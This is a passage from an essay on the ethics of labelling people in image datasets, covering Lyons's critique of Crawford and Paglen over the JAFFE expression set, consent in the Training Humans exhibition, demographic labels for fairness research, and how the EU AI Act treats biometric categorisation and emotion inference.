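Facial expressions raise a similar problem, since "smiling" describes a face and "happy" describes a feeling. Crawford and Paglen used JAFFE (Japanese Female Facial Expression), a set of facial expressions, as their model of how a training set works. They wrote that it was intended to help machines recognise emotions, and that it assumes a fixed relationship between a woman's expression and her true emotional state. Lyons created JAFFE with two psychologists, Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), Lyons rejects almost every statement Crawford and Paglen make about the set.

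In 1996, women at Kyushu University in Japan photographed themselves posing six expressions and a neutral face. The public version has 213 pictures of ten women. Another 60 Japanese women used a five-point scale to rate how strongly each picture expressed happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, disgust and fear. The researchers wanted to test a mathematical model of how the brain represents faces by checking whether pictures that were similar under the model also received similar ratings. The ratings record how observers perceived a face, not what the woman felt, and a note supplied with the pictures warns that no expression is purely one emotion.

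Lyons is persuasive about JAFFE's original purpose, so Crawford and Paglen were wrong about what its makers assumed. But he also co-wrote a 1998 paper that trained a neural network to classify the pictures, and JAFFE later became a common benchmark for such programs. Lyons concedes that users who haven't read the documentation might take the labels for emotions, and some later users may well have done so.

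The journal *AI & Society* republished the essay in June 2021. That November, Crawford and Paglen's *Correction to: Excavating AI* (2021) announced that the editor had removed the sentence about JAFFE's purpose. The correction withdraws none of the essay's arguments about ImageNet.

JAFFE's ratings also give some support to the view that people don't all read pictures the same way. The observers' highest rating matched the intended expression for every happy picture and for 80% of the angry ones, but for only 25% of the fearful ones, when guessing would give about 17%. Lyons also reports a later comparison between countries:

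| Posed expression (one picture each) | Japanese participants who agreed | American participants who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 82% | 34% |
| Disgust | 66% | 18% |

These two examples are not averages, but they show how much a label can depend on who provides it. "Most Japanese participants saw anger" would be a sound label for the first picture because it describes the viewers, but "angry" would not be, since the woman was posing.

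### Consent and accuracy

Lyons also accuses Crawford and Paglen of ignoring consent in their own work. Their exhibition *Training Humans* in Milan and a second one at a Prada fashion event in Paris displayed JAFFE pictures without permission. The women photographed had agreed only to non-commercial scientific research. The Fondazione Prada, which hosted the Milan show, claimed that the exhibition was such research, but it sold tickets and a catalogue containing the pictures.

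Photographs of the exhibits spread online, and Getty Images offered for sale one that showed a recognisable JAFFE volunteer. She was "shocked and dismayed" when Lyons told her, and he persuaded Getty to take the photograph down. Crawford had said in an interview that people who saw their own faces in the exhibition could have them removed, but Lyons replies that consent has to come first.

The journal's editor later removed a figure from the essay because of copyright and consent concerns. In *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist*, Lyons (2021) writes that Paglen accused him on Twitter of harassment and of trying to shut down Paglen's publications. Lyons denies the accusations.

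Crawford and Paglen's inconsistency does not refute the argument about consent, which Lyons shares. The volunteer's reaction supports that argument, since she had agreed to one use of her picture and was upset by another.

Consent and accuracy are separate matters, although Luccioni and Crawford include the lack of consent in their definition of automated essentialism. Consent can justify collecting and labelling a picture, but it doesn't make what a model infers from the picture sound. Even if a man agrees to appear in a dataset as a "debtor", a model can't learn from his photograph how to spot debtors. A swimmer photographed without being asked may object even though the label is correct.

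Luccioni and Crawford also welcome Meta's Casual Conversations dataset, in which paid volunteers stated their own age and gender. They therefore object mainly to other people deciding someone's identity from a picture, and less to the categories themselves.

### Labelling people to measure unfairness

A complete ban on labelling people from photographs would rule out the demographic labels that Yang and colleagues consider necessary for studying unfairness in models. The critics also judge race and gender from photographs, as Luccioni and Crawford do when they write that the "rapper" category contains only Black men.

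They could reply that their observation describes a category and does not attach a lasting label to any one man. This difference is real and supports the ImageNet team's decision to keep the labels for individual pictures private. The team's workers judged how people look, which also suits the purpose, because people often discriminate based on how someone looks to them.

Workers could answer "unsure" about gender, whereas ImageNet Roulette had no "unsure" option. The result was "unsure" for 58.2% of the pictures in "birth", which show newborn babies, and 16.5% of those in "scuba diver", where masks and suits hide the person.

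Yang and colleagues list predicting sexual orientation, and "arguably" annotating gender, among the ethically questionable uses of labels. They sensibly advise judging each application separately, but they give no test for doing so. Judging by the four labels above, it may help to ask whether the picture shows what the label means, and what happens to the person if the label is wrong.

An accurate label can also do harm. A camera might correctly identify everyone carrying a banner at a protest, and the police might use that information against them. Lyons argues that better categories will never fix surveillance, because surveillance gives whoever is watching power over other people. The writers he criticises largely agree with him on this.

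### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates how organisations use such systems. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that categorise individuals from biometric data, such as their faces, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Systems that infer other sensitive or protected characteristics from biometric data count as high-risk, so they are legal but subject to stricter rules.

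The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission gives equal representation of all demographic groups in a dataset as one reason for such labelling. The law therefore does not rule out the kind of count that the ImageNet team made, provided that the pictures were acquired lawfully. A separate ban covers building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. That ban probably would not apply to ImageNet, which was not built to recognise individuals.

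The Act also bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble distinguishes emotions from "readily apparent expressions" such as a smile or a frown. Software at work may detect a smile but may not infer from it that someone is happy. This is close to the distinction between what is visible in a picture and what a label adds.

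The ban on inferring personal traits is based on how sensitive a trait is, not on whether a photograph can reveal it. Guessing from people's faces who is in debt would be as unsound as guessing their politics, but the ban does not cover debt. Other rules, such as those on data protection or credit scoring, might stop a company from doing this, depending on how it used the guesses.
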